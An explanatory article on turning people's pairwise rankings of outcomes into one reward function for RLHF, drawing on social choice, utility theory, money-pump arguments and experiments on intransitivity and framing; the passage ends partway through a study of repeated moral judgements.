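# Can people's rankings of outcomes be combined into one reward function?

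## What does it mean to turn rankings of outcomes into a reward?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts or gives an answer, a rule turns the result into a number, and training adjusts the system so that results with high numbers become more common. The number is called the reward, and the rule is called the reward function. For some tasks, a programmer can write the rule down. In chess, for example, it can give one point for a win and nothing for a loss. Nobody knows how to write the rule for a helpful answer, a kind tone or a properly cleaned table, so developers often ask people an easier question, which of two results is better, and estimate the reward from their answers.

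People may rank the outcomes differently, but a reward function gives each outcome only one number. Economists and voting theorists worked on this problem long before anyone trained a chatbot. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) connect that work to AI alignment. They argue that when people really disagree, fitting a reward to their answers is a way of making a collective decision, not just a measurement.

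### Preferences, utilities and rewards

Suppose a machine could set the weather in a mountain valley, and its builders needed a reward function for it. Everyone with a stake in the valley belongs to one of three groups, and each group ranks the same four outcomes.

| Group | Share of people | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 40% | rain | sun | snow | flood |
| Holidaymakers | 35% | sun | snow | rain | flood |
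| Skiers | 25% | snow | rain | sun | flood |

Everyone ranks flood last, but no pair of the other three outcomes is in the same order in every row.

A person's preference relation specifies, for every pair of outcomes, which one the person ranks higher or whether they rank the two equally. For example, four outcomes such as rain, sun, snow and flood make six pairs. A farmer might prefer rain to sun, rain to snow, rain to flood, sun to snow, sun to flood, and snow to flood. Together, these preferences form a ranking from best to worst: rain, sun, snow, flood.

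A utility function replaces the list with numbers, giving a higher number to the preferred outcome in each pair. For a farmer who prefers rain, then sun, then snow, then flood, the numbers could be 3, 2, 1 and 0. They could also be 3, 2, 1 and −999, because the order is the same. The numbers are ordinal if only their order means anything, and cardinal if the relative sizes of the gaps between them do too. If they are cardinal, the first set means that going from snow to flood is as bad for the farmer as going from rain to sun, while the second means it is a thousand times as bad. The table doesn't show which set is right, because both fit the same ranking.

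The difference matters when a machine's choices involve risk. Suppose it can either guarantee sun or try for rain, with a 99% chance of rain and a 1% chance of a flood. Under the first set of numbers, trying for rain gives an average reward of 2.97, compared with 2 for sun, so a machine that maximises average reward tries for rain. Under the second set, trying for rain gives an average of −7.02, so the machine chooses sun.

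Turning rankings into a reward means taking a utility function, which describes a person's preferences, and using it as the target of a machine's training. Christiano, Leike and colleagues made this link explicit in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They say that a reward function "generates" a person's preferences if the person prefers one stretch of behaviour to another whenever the first has the higher total reward. This definition is convenient, but it assumes that such a function exists. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training with human feedback, Lambert objects that the field moved too easily from preferences to rewards. He argues that a reward is a single number by construction, while human preferences are unstable and not obviously reducible to a single number.

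An annotator is a person who compares or ranks outcomes or answers to supply training data. Context is any circumstance that changes how a person ranks the same two outcomes. For example, a farmer who wants rain during a drought may prefer sun when cut hay is drying in the field. Hidden context is context that affected the answers but isn't recorded in the data, including who gave them. If a file records "rain over sun" but not that the annotator was a farmer, that fact is hidden context.

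### The training pipeline

The usual name for the procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback. It has three steps.

Developers begin by collecting comparisons. Annotators see a prompt (the user's question or instruction) and two or more candidate answers, then choose the best or rank them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed annotators between four and nine answers at a time and broke each ranking into pairs. A ranking of four answers gives six comparisons, as the farmer's list does, and a ranking of nine gives 36. Annotators could instead rate each answer separately, say from 1 to 5, and some interfaces also let them mark how much better one answer is than another. But according to Lambert, almost everyone trains on pairs labeled only "chosen" and "rejected", and stores the ratings separately. Those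 pairs don't record how much better the annotator thought the chosen answer was.

The developers then fit a reward model, a learned program that estimates the reward from people's comparisons. It is typically a language model modified to take a prompt and an answer and output one number. Fitting adjusts the program until the answers people chose tend to score higher than those they rejected. Developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring A to B is a fixed S-shaped function of A's score minus B's. Only differences between scores affect this fit, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set zero at the average score of the answers their annotators had written.

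Reinforcement learning uses a reward model because it may need judgements on far more attempts than any team of annotators could assess. The model therefore has to extrapolate. Halpern and colleagues list three ways it does so: from the answers people judged to answers nobody has seen, from the collected prompts to new ones, and from a small group of annotators to everyone who will use the system.

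In the last step the developers train the system to score highly. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Because the reward model is only an estimate, developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the system they started with. In the version of Ouyang and colleagues the core of what training maximises is the average of

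$$r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of answer *y* to prompt *x*, π is the probability that the system in training gives that answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting system gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a small β, even a slight gap between two scores can move a great deal of probability from one answer to the other. Halpern and colleagues point out the consequence: an error that looked minor when the reward model was fitted can grow large in the behaviour of the finished system.

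### Where the method came from

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train simulated robots and Atari game-playing systems on tasks for which nobody could write down a good reward. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marked one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. The researchers left the incomparable pairs out of the data. The reward model learned from the remaining answers while the system learned from the reward model. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

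Five years later Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied the method to GPT-3, a large language model that continued text fluently but often didn't do what users asked. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers for a preliminary round of training and then ranked answers from the model. Changing the training target in this way clearly improved the resulting models, called InstructGPT, by the contractors' standards. They preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

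### What human comparisons still do

Developers now have other sources of reward. When a program can check an answer, such as a sum or a piece of code that must pass a test, the check can supply the reward. In Lambert's account, developers use preferences when there is no right answer, such as when deciding which of two poems is better or which explanation is clearer. A program can also produce comparisons without people. It can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one, or an answer that follows an instruction to write in lower case with one that doesn't, and label the winner.

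Anthropic still uses human choices to improve its models, but its documents from 2026 give little idea of how much those choices count relative to its written principles. The *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 describes a stage of training, after the model has learned from a huge body of text, that aims at the values in a written constitution. It also reports that workers hired through outside platforms help to improve Anthropic's models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, which could include choices made by people, by other models or by both.

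OpenAI's documents are less clear on this point. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists people's interactions with ChatGPT and other products, examples of office work made by experienced professionals, and synthetic data from earlier models. It mentions neither comparisons nor reward models, but the form covers data sources, not training methods, so the omission is weak evidence that OpenAI has stopped using them. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* attributes part of the model's better conduct to "our grading during reinforcement learning", but people, programs or other models could have done that grading.

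La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA*, an article about a study of 35 European workers, quotes the general instructions of Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. The worker reads a conversation, evaluates two models' replies to the same instruction, decides which is better and justifies the choice. One worker, a Spanish mathematician, describes checking each reply against the project's criteria before picking a winner: whether it follows the instructions, is factually correct, uses the right register and is well laid out. Such a list of criteria is called a rubric, and here it guides the comparison but does not replace it. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that platforms of this type now also recruit lawyers, programmers and investment bankers, so the annotators have changed more than the task has.

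Outsiders cannot tell whether any one of these judgements was used to train a reward model or only to test a finished system. Lambert complains more generally that commercial training is closed, so outsiders cannot check whether a model reflects the instructions its annotators received.

Written principles do not solve the problem of combining preferences either. Somebody has to choose the principles and decide what happens when they conflict, and Halpern and colleagues note that this raises the same problem again, for principles instead of outcomes. In the valley, a rule against causing floods would be easy to write because every group would accept it, but a rule for choosing between rain and sun would need the farmers and the holidaymakers to agree on something they rank differently.

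### Where the step to one number can fail

Suppose the valley's data contain both "rain over sun" and "sun over rain", with no names or dates. These opposite rankings could have several causes, which call for different remedies.

Even one person's rankings may be too inconsistent to represent with numbers. Suppose a farmer picks rain over sun, sun over snow, and snow over rain. No set of numbers can match these answers, because rain would need a higher number than itself. Some inconsistency is just carelessness, which developers can allow for. Christiano and colleagues, for example, assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. But that assumption doesn't help if the farmer calmly gives the same three answers when asked again.

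Or the farmer may be consistent, and the circumstances may have changed between one answer and the next. In that case, the problem is that the data leave out those circumstances. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators judged answers to questions that other people had asked, and could not see where an answer would be used. The researchers also acknowledged that their instructions and the pay influenced the annotators' choices. A reward model fitted to such data learns what people preferred in the annotators' situation, and the system then acts on those preferences in other situations.

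The third possibility is that the two answers came from two people, a farmer and a holidaymaker, who both answered sincerely. Standard practice is to treat conflicting answers as noisy readings of one shared opinion, which more data should make clearer. Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. That figure alone doesn't separate carelessness from real disagreement. To save money, they also had only one contractor label most comparisons, so there was no second answer that could reveal a conflict. They stated that no system can match everyone's preferences at once. In the valley, a single reward still has to score rain above sun, sun above rain, or both the same, and none of the pipeline's three steps includes a decision about which group should give way.

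## When can a number stand for one person's rankings?

A utility function can represent one person's preferences over a finite list of outcomes if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive. Complete means that, for any two outcomes, the person either prefers one or ranks them equally. Transitive means that if the person ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, they also rank A at least as high as C. The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* notes that economists use conditions like these both to describe how people choose and to say how they rationally ought to choose. The second use needs an argument, because experiments can only test how people do choose.

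### Scoring a finite list

The utility function gives each outcome one point for every outcome on the list, including itself, that the person ranks no higher. If a farmer ranks rain first, followed by sun, snow and flood, then rain scores 4 because none of the four outcomes ranks above it. Sun scores 3, snow 2 and flood 1.

This scoring method works for any complete and transitive preferences. Suppose a person ranks A at least as high as B. By transitivity, A earns every point B earns, so A can't score lower. If the person strictly prefers A to B, A also earns the point for A itself, which B doesn't, so A scores higher. Completeness means every pair falls under one of these cases, so the scores always match the person's ranking.

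Scoring fails for the inconsistent farmer, who prefers rain to sun, sun to snow, and snow to rain, because these preferences aren't transitive. Rain earns points for itself, sun and flood; sun for itself, snow and flood; and snow for itself, rain and flood. All three score 3, which would mean the farmer ranks them equally, but the farmer has a definite preference in every pair.

These scores are only ordinal. Their squares, 16, 9, 4 and 1, represent the farmer's ranking equally well, as do any other numbers that preserve the order, because the ranking contains no information about the gaps between outcomes.

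### Using risk to measure the gaps

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences about risk can supply the missing information. They considered lotteries, which give each possible outcome a probability. A 30% chance of rain and a 70% chance of flood is a lottery, and so is certain sun. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) restates the theorem for reinforcement learning. The theorem requires the person's preferences over lotteries to be complete and transitive, and to meet two further conditions.

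Continuity requires a break-even point. If a person ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, there must be some probability *p* at which

$$pA+(1-p)C\sim B,$$

where ∼ means that the person ranks the two sides equally. For a farmer who prefers rain to sun and sun to flood, some mixture of rain and flood must be exactly as good as certain sun. A farmer who would refuse any risk of flood, even one in a billion, to get rain instead of sun breaks this condition.

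Independence requires that mixing the same third outcome into both sides doesn't change a preference. For every *p* above 0 and below 1,

$$A\succsim B\quad\text{if and only if}\quad pA+(1-p)C\succsim pB+(1-p)C,$$

where ≿ means "ranks at least as high as". Suppose the weather machine has a 50% chance of jamming and producing snow, whatever its setting. A farmer who prefers rain to sun should still want it set to rain, because the setting makes no difference if the machine jams.

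If a person's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function *u* such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. In symbols, if lottery A gives outcome *x*ᵢ with probability *p*ᵢ, and lottery B gives it with probability *q*ᵢ, then

$$A\succsim B\quad\text{if and only if}\quad\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)\;\ge\;\sum_i q_i\,u(x_i).$$

The theorem also runs the other way: anyone who always maximises average utility meets the four conditions.

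The standard gamble finds the numbers by assigning 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst, then comparing the outcomes in between with gambles on those two. Suppose a farmer ranks rain best, sun second and flood worst. The farmer says what chance of rain, with flood as the alternative, would be exactly as good as certain sun. If the answer is 30%, the utility of sun is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. For this farmer, sun is closer in value to flood than to rain, perhaps because another dry month would kill the crop.

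Once every outcome has such a number, a lottery's utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a lottery offers an even chance of rain or sun. By independence, the farmer can replace sun with its equivalent, a 30% chance of rain and a 70% chance of flood, without making the lottery better or worse. The lottery then gives a 65% chance of rain and a 35% chance of flood, so its utility is 0.65, the average of 1 and 0.3. Any lottery can be reduced to a chance of rain or flood in the same way, and the farmer prefers the one with the higher chance of rain.

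The utility function is unique except for its scale and zero point, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If flood is −100 and rain is 100, sun becomes −40. The gap from sun to rain is still seven-thirds of the gap from flood to sun, so the relative sizes of the gaps are now meaningful. Bowling and colleagues show that a person can compare gaps without numbers. If the farmer is indifferent between a coin toss for rain or flood and a coin toss for sun or snow, then the gap from sun to rain is as large as the gap from flood to snow.

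A single gamble would therefore distinguish between the two sets of numbers that fitted the farmers' ranking earlier. If rain, sun, snow and flood are 3, 2, 1 and 0, sun is as good as a gamble with a two-thirds chance of rain and a one-third chance of flood. If flood is −999 instead, the chance of rain would have to be about 99.9% for the gamble to match sun. Training data that record only "chosen" and "rejected" contain no gambles. In a reward model based on Bradley–Terry, the gaps between scores come from how often people choose one answer over another. This is a different measurement and needs its own justification.

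The theorem doesn't imply that utility measures pleasure or need. A farmer might demand a high chance of rain because floods are terrible or because gambling is unpleasant, and the utility number would be the same either way. Each person's scale is separate, so a farmer's 0.3 isn't necessarily worth less than a skier's 0.6.

### Sorting a long list

A list of 1,000 outcomes contains 499,500 pairs, but a good sorting method needs fewer than 9,000 questions to rank the whole list. For 100,000 outcomes, it needs up to about 1.6 million questions, compared with roughly five billion pairs. It needs fewer questions because it relies on transitivity. If a farmer has put rain above sun and sun above snow, the farmer doesn't have to compare rain and snow.

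But because nobody checks the skipped pairs, one wrong answer can put an outcome far from its correct place. Suppose a person has sorted 1,000 outcomes and needs to place one more, which belongs at the top. An efficient method first compares it with the middle outcome. If the person carelessly answers "worse", the method searches only the bottom half. Even if every later answer is correct, the new outcome ends up about 500 places too low, and no contradiction reveals the mistake.

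Such mistakes are likely in a long session. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer 10% of questions at random. At that rate, a person answering 9,000 questions would answer about 900 at random and get about half of those wrong, or 450. This is partly why developers avoid exact sorting and instead fit a reward model to many overlapping comparisons, so that the others can outweigh a mistake in one.

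Measuring the gaps between outcomes takes even more questions than ranking them. A standard gamble that halves the range of possible answers with each yes-or-no question needs about seven questions to place one outcome's utility within one percentage point, so a list of 1,000 outcomes needs nearly 7,000. A language model could give far more than 1,000 answers to a single prompt.

### The money pump

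The usual argument for transitivity is that people who violate it can be led to pay for nothing. Suppose the machine is set to rain, and its operator offers the inconsistent farmer a switch to snow. The farmer prefers snow to rain, so accepts. The operator then offers a switch to sun, and the farmer accepts again. Finally, the operator offers to switch back to rain for a dollar. If preferring rain to sun is worth at least a dollar to the farmer, the farmer pays and ends up with the original weather and one dollar less, and the operator can repeat the cycle.

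This version works only on a farmer who doesn't look ahead. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosophical defence of these conditions as rules of rationality, concedes this. A farmer who knows the full sequence can see that accepting sun will lead to paying for rain. The farmer prefers snow to rain and a dollar less, so stops at snow and loses nothing.

The operator can get round this by changing the order of the offers. The machine again starts at rain, and the farmer knows in advance what is coming:

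1. Pay a dollar to keep rain and end the bargaining.
2. If the farmer refuses, switch to sun for free and end the bargaining.
3. If the farmer refuses again, switch to snow for free or keep rain for free.

Looking ahead, the farmer expects to take snow at the last offer, because the farmer prefers snow to rain. The second offer is therefore a choice between sun and snow, and the farmer would take sun. So the first offer is a choice between sun and rain with a dollar gone. The farmer prefers rain to sun by more than a dollar, and so pays the dollar, even though refusing all three offers would have kept rain for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this the Upfront Money Pump. Foresight doesn't prevent it, because the farmer pays as a result of looking ahead.

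The main reply is that a sensible farmer would plan to refuse every offer and then stick to the plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. But at the last offer, the plan requires the farmer to keep rain despite preferring snow. If the preference hasn't changed, following the plan means acting against it. If making the plan has changed the preference, the farmer has escaped the pump by giving up the cycle, which was the argument's recommendation.

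That answer assumes that only the options still open should matter to a choice. Someone who thinks that having made a plan is a reason to keep it will reject this assumption, and the book argues against such a reason by appealing to what seems irrational, which isn't a proof. But the farmer still has to explain why a plan should outweigh what the farmer wants when the time comes, and the argument is strong against anyone who can't. It doesn't depend on anyone meeting a greedy operator, because it treats preferences as irrational if there is any possible situation in which they would force a person to pay for nothing.

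Even then, the money pump argument doesn't rule out every violation of transitivity. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic version applies only to cycles in which every preference is strict. Suppose a farmer can't tell 10 millimetres of rain from 11, or 11 from 12, and is indifferent within each pair, but can tell 10 from 12 and prefers 12. These preferences violate transitivity, but the classic money pump can't exploit them because they don't form a cycle of strict preferences.

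Mongin credits the philosopher Johan Gustafsson with an extension that uses lotteries. Suppose a roll of a die decides how much rain falls:

| Lottery | Roll of 1 or 2 | Roll of 3 or 4 | Roll of 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12 mm | 10 mm | 11 mm |
| Y | 10 mm | 11 mm | 12 mm |
| Z | 11 mm | 12 mm | 10 mm |

The farmer prefers X to Y on a roll of 1 or 2 and is indifferent between them on any other roll. If an option that is sometimes better and never worse is preferable overall, the farmer should prefer X to Y. The same reasoning puts Y above Z, and Z above X, although all three lotteries offer the same amounts with the same chances. The farmer then has a cycle of strict preferences, and the operator can run the pump. The extension's conclusion is no more certain than the extra principle about lotteries that it relies on.

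The argument also leaves open which of the three preferences the inconsistent farmer should drop. An AI developer who scores rain at 3, sun at 2 and snow at 1 makes that choice for the farmer by dropping the preference for snow over rain.

### Limits on risk

*Money-Pump Arguments* also offers money pumps for independence, but its argument for continuity only comes close to being one. Suppose the farmer who prefers certain sun to any lottery between rain and flood, however unlikely the flood, values rain at ten dollars more than sun. The farmer would then pay just under ten dollars to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of flood from an otherwise certain day of rain, and just as much to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance. That looks excessive, but it isn't a full money pump, because the farmer gets some safety for the money.

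Independence rules out a more common way of thinking about safety. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a fixed limit, such as "maximise this, but keep the average of that above zero", can violate it. Suppose people in the valley want as much rain as possible, provided that the chance of a flood is no higher than 1%. Certain sun is then better than a lottery with a 98% chance of rain and a 2% chance of flood, because the lottery exceeds the limit. But if a coin toss decides between the lottery and sun, the total chance of a flood is only 1%. The toss is within the limit and offers some rain, so it is better than certain sun. This violates independence because mixing the same chance of sun into both options has reversed the preference.

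A defender of independence can answer that if the coin lands heads, the valley faces the 2% risk that the rule was meant to forbid. That is a good reason to doubt this rule, but it is less clear that limiting risk is irrational in general, since people may care about the total risk they take on, judged in advance. Either way, keeping risk under a limit is a different goal from maximising the average of one fixed reward.

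### Outcomes that are hard to compare

Completeness may be the hardest condition to defend. For example, someone might compare a flood that kills 1,000 people with one that everyone escapes but that destroys an ancient city with all its temples, libraries and works of art. Some people will say at once that the deaths are worse, but others may think carefully and still not rank either disaster above the other.

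A person can be torn between the two disasters without ranking them as equal. Suppose the flood kills 999 people instead of 1,000. That is clearly better, so if the original disasters were tied, the smaller flood must now be better than losing the city. But the person may well still be torn, in which case they weren't indifferent, and the preference relation has a gap.

Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, illustrates it with careers. If neither a career in law nor one in philosophy seems better to someone, adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary needn't make the law career seem better. One objection is that one career is better and the person just doesn't know which. Chang responds with an example about taste. Someone who has tried a cup of coffee and a cup of tea can judge that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant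 tea wouldn't taste better than the coffee either. Nobody is in a better position to know what tastes better to that person.

The reply works less well for disasters, because their badness isn't a matter of one person's taste. There may be an undiscovered fact about which of two disasters is worse, but that wouldn't show that people's preferences are complete, because an annotator who can't work out which is worse may have no preference to report.

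Chang argues that such things are comparable, through a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being on a par. Losing the city is clearly better than a flood that kills ten million people, so those two are comparable. If one death fewer can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, then lowering the death toll one person at a time leaves losing the city comparable with a flood that kills 1,000. But by the small-improvement argument, neither of these is better and they aren't equal, so some other relation must hold between them.

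In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that the argument for parity relies on the vagueness of "comparable". The same reasoning would make a single grain of sand a heap, since removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Elson's objection makes parity doubtful, but it doesn't remove the gap in the person's preferences. Any two numbers are either equal or one is higher, so a single utility function can't represent parity or incomparability. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies this to AI and concludes that a reward function can encode only goals that involve no incomparability.

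A money pump can also be used to argue for completeness. Suppose a person can't rank losing the city against a flood that kills 1,000, or against one that kills 1,001. The person could switch from the first flood to losing the city, and then to the second flood. Neither switch goes against a preference, but together they lead to one more death. Still, the person doesn't have to make both switches.

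*Money-Pump Arguments* constructs a longer sequence to supply the force. The person begins with the flood that kills 1,000 and can keep it by refusing four offers, each of which would end the bargaining:

1. Accept 1,001 deaths.
2. Accept 1,002 deaths.
3. Lose the city instead.
4. Lose the city and its harbour instead.

Suppose the person is torn between any of these death tolls and either loss of property. The person might then accept or refuse the last offer, so refusing the third risks losing the harbour as well as the city and cannot lead to anything the person prefers to losing the city alone. A cautious person would therefore accept the third offer. The second offer is then a choice between 1,002 deaths and losing the city, and the person could choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks 1,002 deaths and cannot lead to anything the person prefers to 1,001. The cautious person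 accepts 1,001 deaths, though refusing every offer would have kept the toll at 1,000.

The case for completeness is weaker than the case against cycles, because a plan is a better defence here than it was for the inconsistent farmer. The person can decide to refuse every offer unless they prefer a later one. They never do, so the plan never requires them to act against a preference. The book replies that abandoning the plan at the last offer wouldn't be irrational either. That may be true, but people often settle on one of two options they can't rank and then stick with it, and it is hard to see what they have done wrong.

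The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that many people in the field don't regard completeness as a requirement of rationality. Most decision theorists require only that the gaps in a ranking can be filled in without breaking the other conditions. The person torn between the disasters meets this requirement. Losing the city could go above the flood that kills 999 or below the flood that kills 1,000, and the completed ranking would be transitive either way.

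A reward function needs a complete ranking, but when a person can't compare some outcomes, their preferences don't determine which complete ranking to use. Leaving those pairs out of the data doesn't avoid the choice. Christiano and colleagues discarded pairs of clips that people had marked as impossible to compare, but the reward model could still score both clips. Those scores, extrapolated from other answers, put one clip above the other or made them equal without any judgement from the person about that pair.

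### Adding rewards over time

So far each outcome has had one number. But a robot or a weather machine acts repeatedly, and reinforcement learning usually gives it a reward at each step and trains it to maximise the total. Bowling and colleagues ask when such a total can represent a person's preferences over whole histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions.

The four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions are enough to give every history a utility. A developer could then define the reward for each new step as the amount it adds to the history's utility. But that reward may depend on everything that happened before, so the system would need a complete memory of the past to calculate it. For example, rain might get a high reward after a month of drought but a low one after a month of storms.

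For a reward that depends only on the latest step, called a Markov reward, the person's preferences must meet a fifth condition. In its simplest form, it says that if two histories are equally likely and an extra step must come before one of them, the person doesn't care which. More generally, putting the same step *t* in front of two histories must multiply the gap between them by a fixed factor γ(*t*) between 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when their utility has the form

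$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where *t* · *h* is step *t* followed by history *h*, *r*(*t*) is the reward for the step, and an empty history has utility 0. With γ equal to 1, rewards simply add up. A smaller γ makes what comes later count for less. If rain brings a reward of 1, sun 0.3, and γ is 0.9, rain today and sun tomorrow are worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 1.27.

Ordinary preferences can fail this condition. Suppose a farmer wants exactly one rainy day out of the next two and doesn't mind which. Rain then sun, and sun then rain, should both score higher than two days of rain or two days of sun. But the two good histories together contain one reward for rain and one for sun on each day. The two bad histories contain the same four rewards, so the totals are equal and the good histories can't both score higher than the bad ones. Discounting doesn't help, because the farmer wants sun after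 rain and rain after sun, and multiplying the second day's rewards by a γ between 0 and 1 can't change which is larger.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved more generally that some tasks have no Markov reward that captures them. It also gave efficient methods for checking whether a task has such a reward and for constructing it if so. A simple change solves the farmer's problem: each day's record can include whether it rained the day before, so that the reward can depend on both days. But the developer has to know that the previous day's weather matters.

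Christiano and colleagues assumed that rewards add up when they defined a preference between clips by the total reward in each. Ouyang and colleagues' reward model gave one score to a complete answer, so it didn't need to divide the answer's value among separate steps. Developers make the additive assumption again when a system has to carry out a long task and they score each step separately.

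## Do people's rankings meet these conditions?

People's choices usually come close to fitting one ranking. But experimenters can get people to break transitivity and independence, and to rank the same two outcomes differently when the wording or the date changes. A developer needs to know whether such an answer was a mistake or one the person would stand by, but a single recorded answer doesn't show which.

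### Cycles and changing moods

The best-known attempt to produce cycles is by the psychologist Amos Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*. He offered people pairs from these five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 in 24 | $5.00 |
| B | 8 in 24 | $4.75 |
| C | 9 in 24 | $4.50 |
| D | 10 in 24 | $4.25 |
| E | 11 in 24 | $4.00 |

He drew each chance of winning as the shaded part of a disc, without numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. From 18 Harvard students he picked eight whose early choices suggested that they might cycle, and each of them compared every pair 20 times. Most of the eight tended to take the bigger prize when the gambles were neighbours, choosing A over B, B over C, and so on to D over E. But the difference in chances between A and E was obvious, and they tended to choose E over A.

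These choices follow a rule of choosing by the chance of winning if the difference is noticeable, and by the prize if it isn't. The rule leads to a cycle whenever several small differences add up to a noticeable one. But Tversky selected both the gambles and the students to make cycles likely, so his experiment can't show how common they are.

The students also didn't always choose the same way, which makes their choices harder to interpret. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, explain that Tversky's conclusion remained controversial because his statistical analysis didn't allow each person to have a different true ranking. In *Transitivity of preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) asked whether people could produce such data if their preferences were transitive at every moment but varied from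 one moment to the next.

A person's combined choices could look like a cycle even if their ranking in each mood has none. Suppose a visitor to the valley has three equally common moods. The visitor ranks the weather like a farmer in one (rain, sun, snow), like a holidaymaker in another (sun, snow, rain), and like a skier in the third (snow, rain, sun). Overall, the visitor picks rain over sun, sun over snow, and snow over rain, each two-thirds of the time.

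There is a limit to what moods can explain. In any transitive ranking, at most two of the preferences "rain over sun", "sun over snow" and "snow over rain" can hold at once, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 2:

$$P(\text{rain}\succ\text{sun})+P(\text{sun}\succ\text{snow})+P(\text{snow}\succ\text{rain})\le 2.$$

The visitor's probabilities add up to 2. The inconsistent farmer's add up to 3, because the farmer has all three preferences on every occasion, and no mixture of moods can produce that total. Regenwetter and colleagues tested this type of model on published data and on data from their own new experiment. They found that data from many of the studies designed to produce cycles were consistent with transitive preferences.

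Staying within the limit doesn't prove that someone's preferences are transitive, though. A person could go round the cycle in one direction on half of all days and in the other direction on the rest. They would then choose each option in a pair 50% of the time, for a total of 1.5, even though they never had a transitive ranking. The debate continues in *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024), which compares explanations in which a better prize can make up for a lower chance of winning with those in which it can't.

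Persistent cycles may be rare, but changing moods also cause problems for a reward model. The visitor has a clear favourite in every mood, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their answers would give rain, sun and snow the same score, because the visitor picks each one as often as they reject it.

### Wording and risk

A utility function gives each outcome one number, however it is described. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, tested whether people's choices also stay the same when the description changes. They asked people to imagine a disease outbreak that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes for fighting it.

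One group of 152 people read that the first programme would save 200 lives, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 people and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Both groups faced the same choice, because if 200 of the 600 live, then 400 die.

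| Wording | Chose the certain result | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 22% | 78% |

Nobody contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one wording. But if the two groups were otherwise alike, the gap of 50 percentage points means that the wording would have changed the choice of at least half the people. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with many more people (over 6,000, in 36 samples) in their "Many Labs" project, and found an effect in the same direction but about half as large. Some of the effect may come from people who read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the two wordings don't describe quite the same outcome.

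People also reliably break independence. The economist Maurice Allais devised choices in 1953 that lead many people to break it, and Kahneman and Tversky tried simpler versions in *Prospect Theory* (1979). In one, 95 people chose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% of them took the certain amount. When the same people chose between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% took the chance of 4,000.

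The second choice is the first with a 75% chance of winning nothing mixed into both sides, so independence requires the same answer. No utility function can fit the two popular answers together. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first answer means that

$$u(3000)>0.8\,u(4000),$$

while the second means that 0.2 *u*(4000) is greater than 0.25 *u*(3000). Multiplying both sides of that by four gives

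$$0.8\,u(4000)>u(3000),$$

which is the opposite. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put the questions from *Prospect Theory* to 4,098 people in 19 countries and reproduced most of the original results, though often in a weaker form.

This is a problem for the standard gamble, which measures utility by asking people to compare a certain outcome with a lottery, because people seem to value certainty in itself. A farmer who gives sun a utility of 0.3 in that comparison might give it a different number if both options were lotteries.

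### Asking again later

Annotators usually answer a question once, so developers don't find out whether an annotator would give the same answer a week later. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (AAAI 2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people the same moral questions repeatedly. For each question, participants chose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, such as how many children depended on the patient, how many years of life a transplant would add, and how much the patient drank before the diagnosis.

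People could take part in up to five sessions over about two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. The researchers analysed the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed all the attention checks.

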